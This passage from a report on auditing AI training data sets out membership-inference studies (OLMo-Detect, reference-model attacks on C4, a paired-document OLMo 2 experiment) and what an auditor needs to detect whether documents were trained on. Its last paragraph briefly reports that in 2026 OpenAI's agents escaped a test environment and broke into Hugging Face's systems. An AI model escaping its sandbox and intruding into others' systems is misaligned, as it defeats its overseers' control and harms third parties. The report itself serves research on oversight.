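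Some kinds of data leave much clearer traces. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI with up to 32 billion parameters. The study matched texts used in training with unused ones for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best tests averaged 0.68. One of them, also among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text.

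The eight most effective tests scored an average of 0.88 on a set of school mathematics problems, 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on scientific papers. Membership inference therefore works worst on much of the material that makes up web-scraped datasets. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts, scores moved by as much as 0.42 in either direction, so comparing unmatched texts can hide a real trace or produce a false one.

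### Buying a better test with compute

More compute helps an auditor only up to a point. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4. To tell whether a target model trained on a document, their test compares it with reference models, only some of which trained on that document. With 128 reference models, the test scored between 0.55 and 0.70 under realistic training conditions, depending on the target's size. Doubling the number to 256 improved the score by only 0.2 percent.

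Repetition made more difference. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

This test is also useless to someone who lacks the dataset, because the reference models have to be trained on random portions of it. Hayes and colleagues could run the test because C4 is public.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closest to an ideal test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They made 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length, source and difficulty, and chose at random which document in each pair a model would see. They then repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of the original training of OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter version, using the same data in the same order except where they swapped in the chosen documents. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's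 own version of the model, which saw none of the paired documents.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which was trained on each document at most once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2.2 percent more probable on average. The used document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But documents varied so much that a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused documents detected only 3.8 percent of the used ones. An improved version detected 8.8 percent.

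Suppose an auditor applies the original test to a million documents, of which a developer used 2,000:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used in training | 76 | 1,924 |
| Not used | 9,980 | 988,020 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged documents would have been in the training data. Documents that appear many times are easier to detect. The test detected 79 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times, although this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

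A collection is much easier to test than a single document, because random variation partly cancels out across many pairs. For a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting real use, the number of pairs needed is roughly

pairs = (2.49 ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Here *d* is 0.0221 ÷ 0.0309, or about 0.72, which gives 12.1 and therefore 13 pairs. The number rises quickly with a worse comparison model:

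| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | not reported |
| The same model before its final training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Same data and order, without the test documents | 0.77 | 13 |

An outside auditor needs the training data and the exact training recipe to build the two best comparison models. An earlier version of the model is a more realistic comparison, but many developers never release one.

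The unused documents also have to come from the same source as the suspected ones. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting even papers it had not trained on. That improvement was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. When the team compared 13 unused papers with unused posts from a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 percent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers would not have corrected this error.

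A publisher could prepare for such a test by choosing some articles at random and keeping them offline. If a developer later copied the rest, the offline articles would be a fair comparison. This would not help with datasets that developers have already collected, and the publisher would still need a suitable comparison model.

The experiment covers one fairly small model and only the last stage of its training, so the number 13 should not be applied to commercial models. Further training to turn the model into a chatbot left 89 percent of the average effect in place, which suggests this step does not erase the traces.

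### When a model repeats its training text

Models sometimes reproduce text from their training data word for word, and Goyal and colleagues cite research on extracting whole books from commercial models. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that a copy was in the data, but it doesn't show whether the copy came from a licensed archive, a pirate site or a reader's blog. A model's failure to repeat a text is very weak evidence that the text was absent, since the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

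Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily text could be extracted and how well membership inference worked. An auditor therefore cannot treat a negative result from one method as support for a negative result from the other.

### What an auditor cannot buy back

Queries can replace access when the auditor wants to measure an average, such as a fairness gap, and can partly replace it for detecting some lies. They cannot replace access when a developer controls the answers and may falsify them. Extra compute made little difference once the auditor had a moderately sized probe or enough reference models.

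When a dataset is undisclosed, membership inference can support a suspicion that it includes a collection of documents, but only if the auditor has those documents, similar ones not used in training and a close comparison model. An auditor who suspects that a developer used a particular newspaper's archive might meet these conditions, but one looking for unknown abuse images, leaked medical records or slurs has no document to start from. Hong and colleagues found credit cards and résumés in CommonPool by searching its images, and no test described here would have led them to those items from a finished model.

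An auditor also needs the freedom to investigate and publish, which none of the experiments varied. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.
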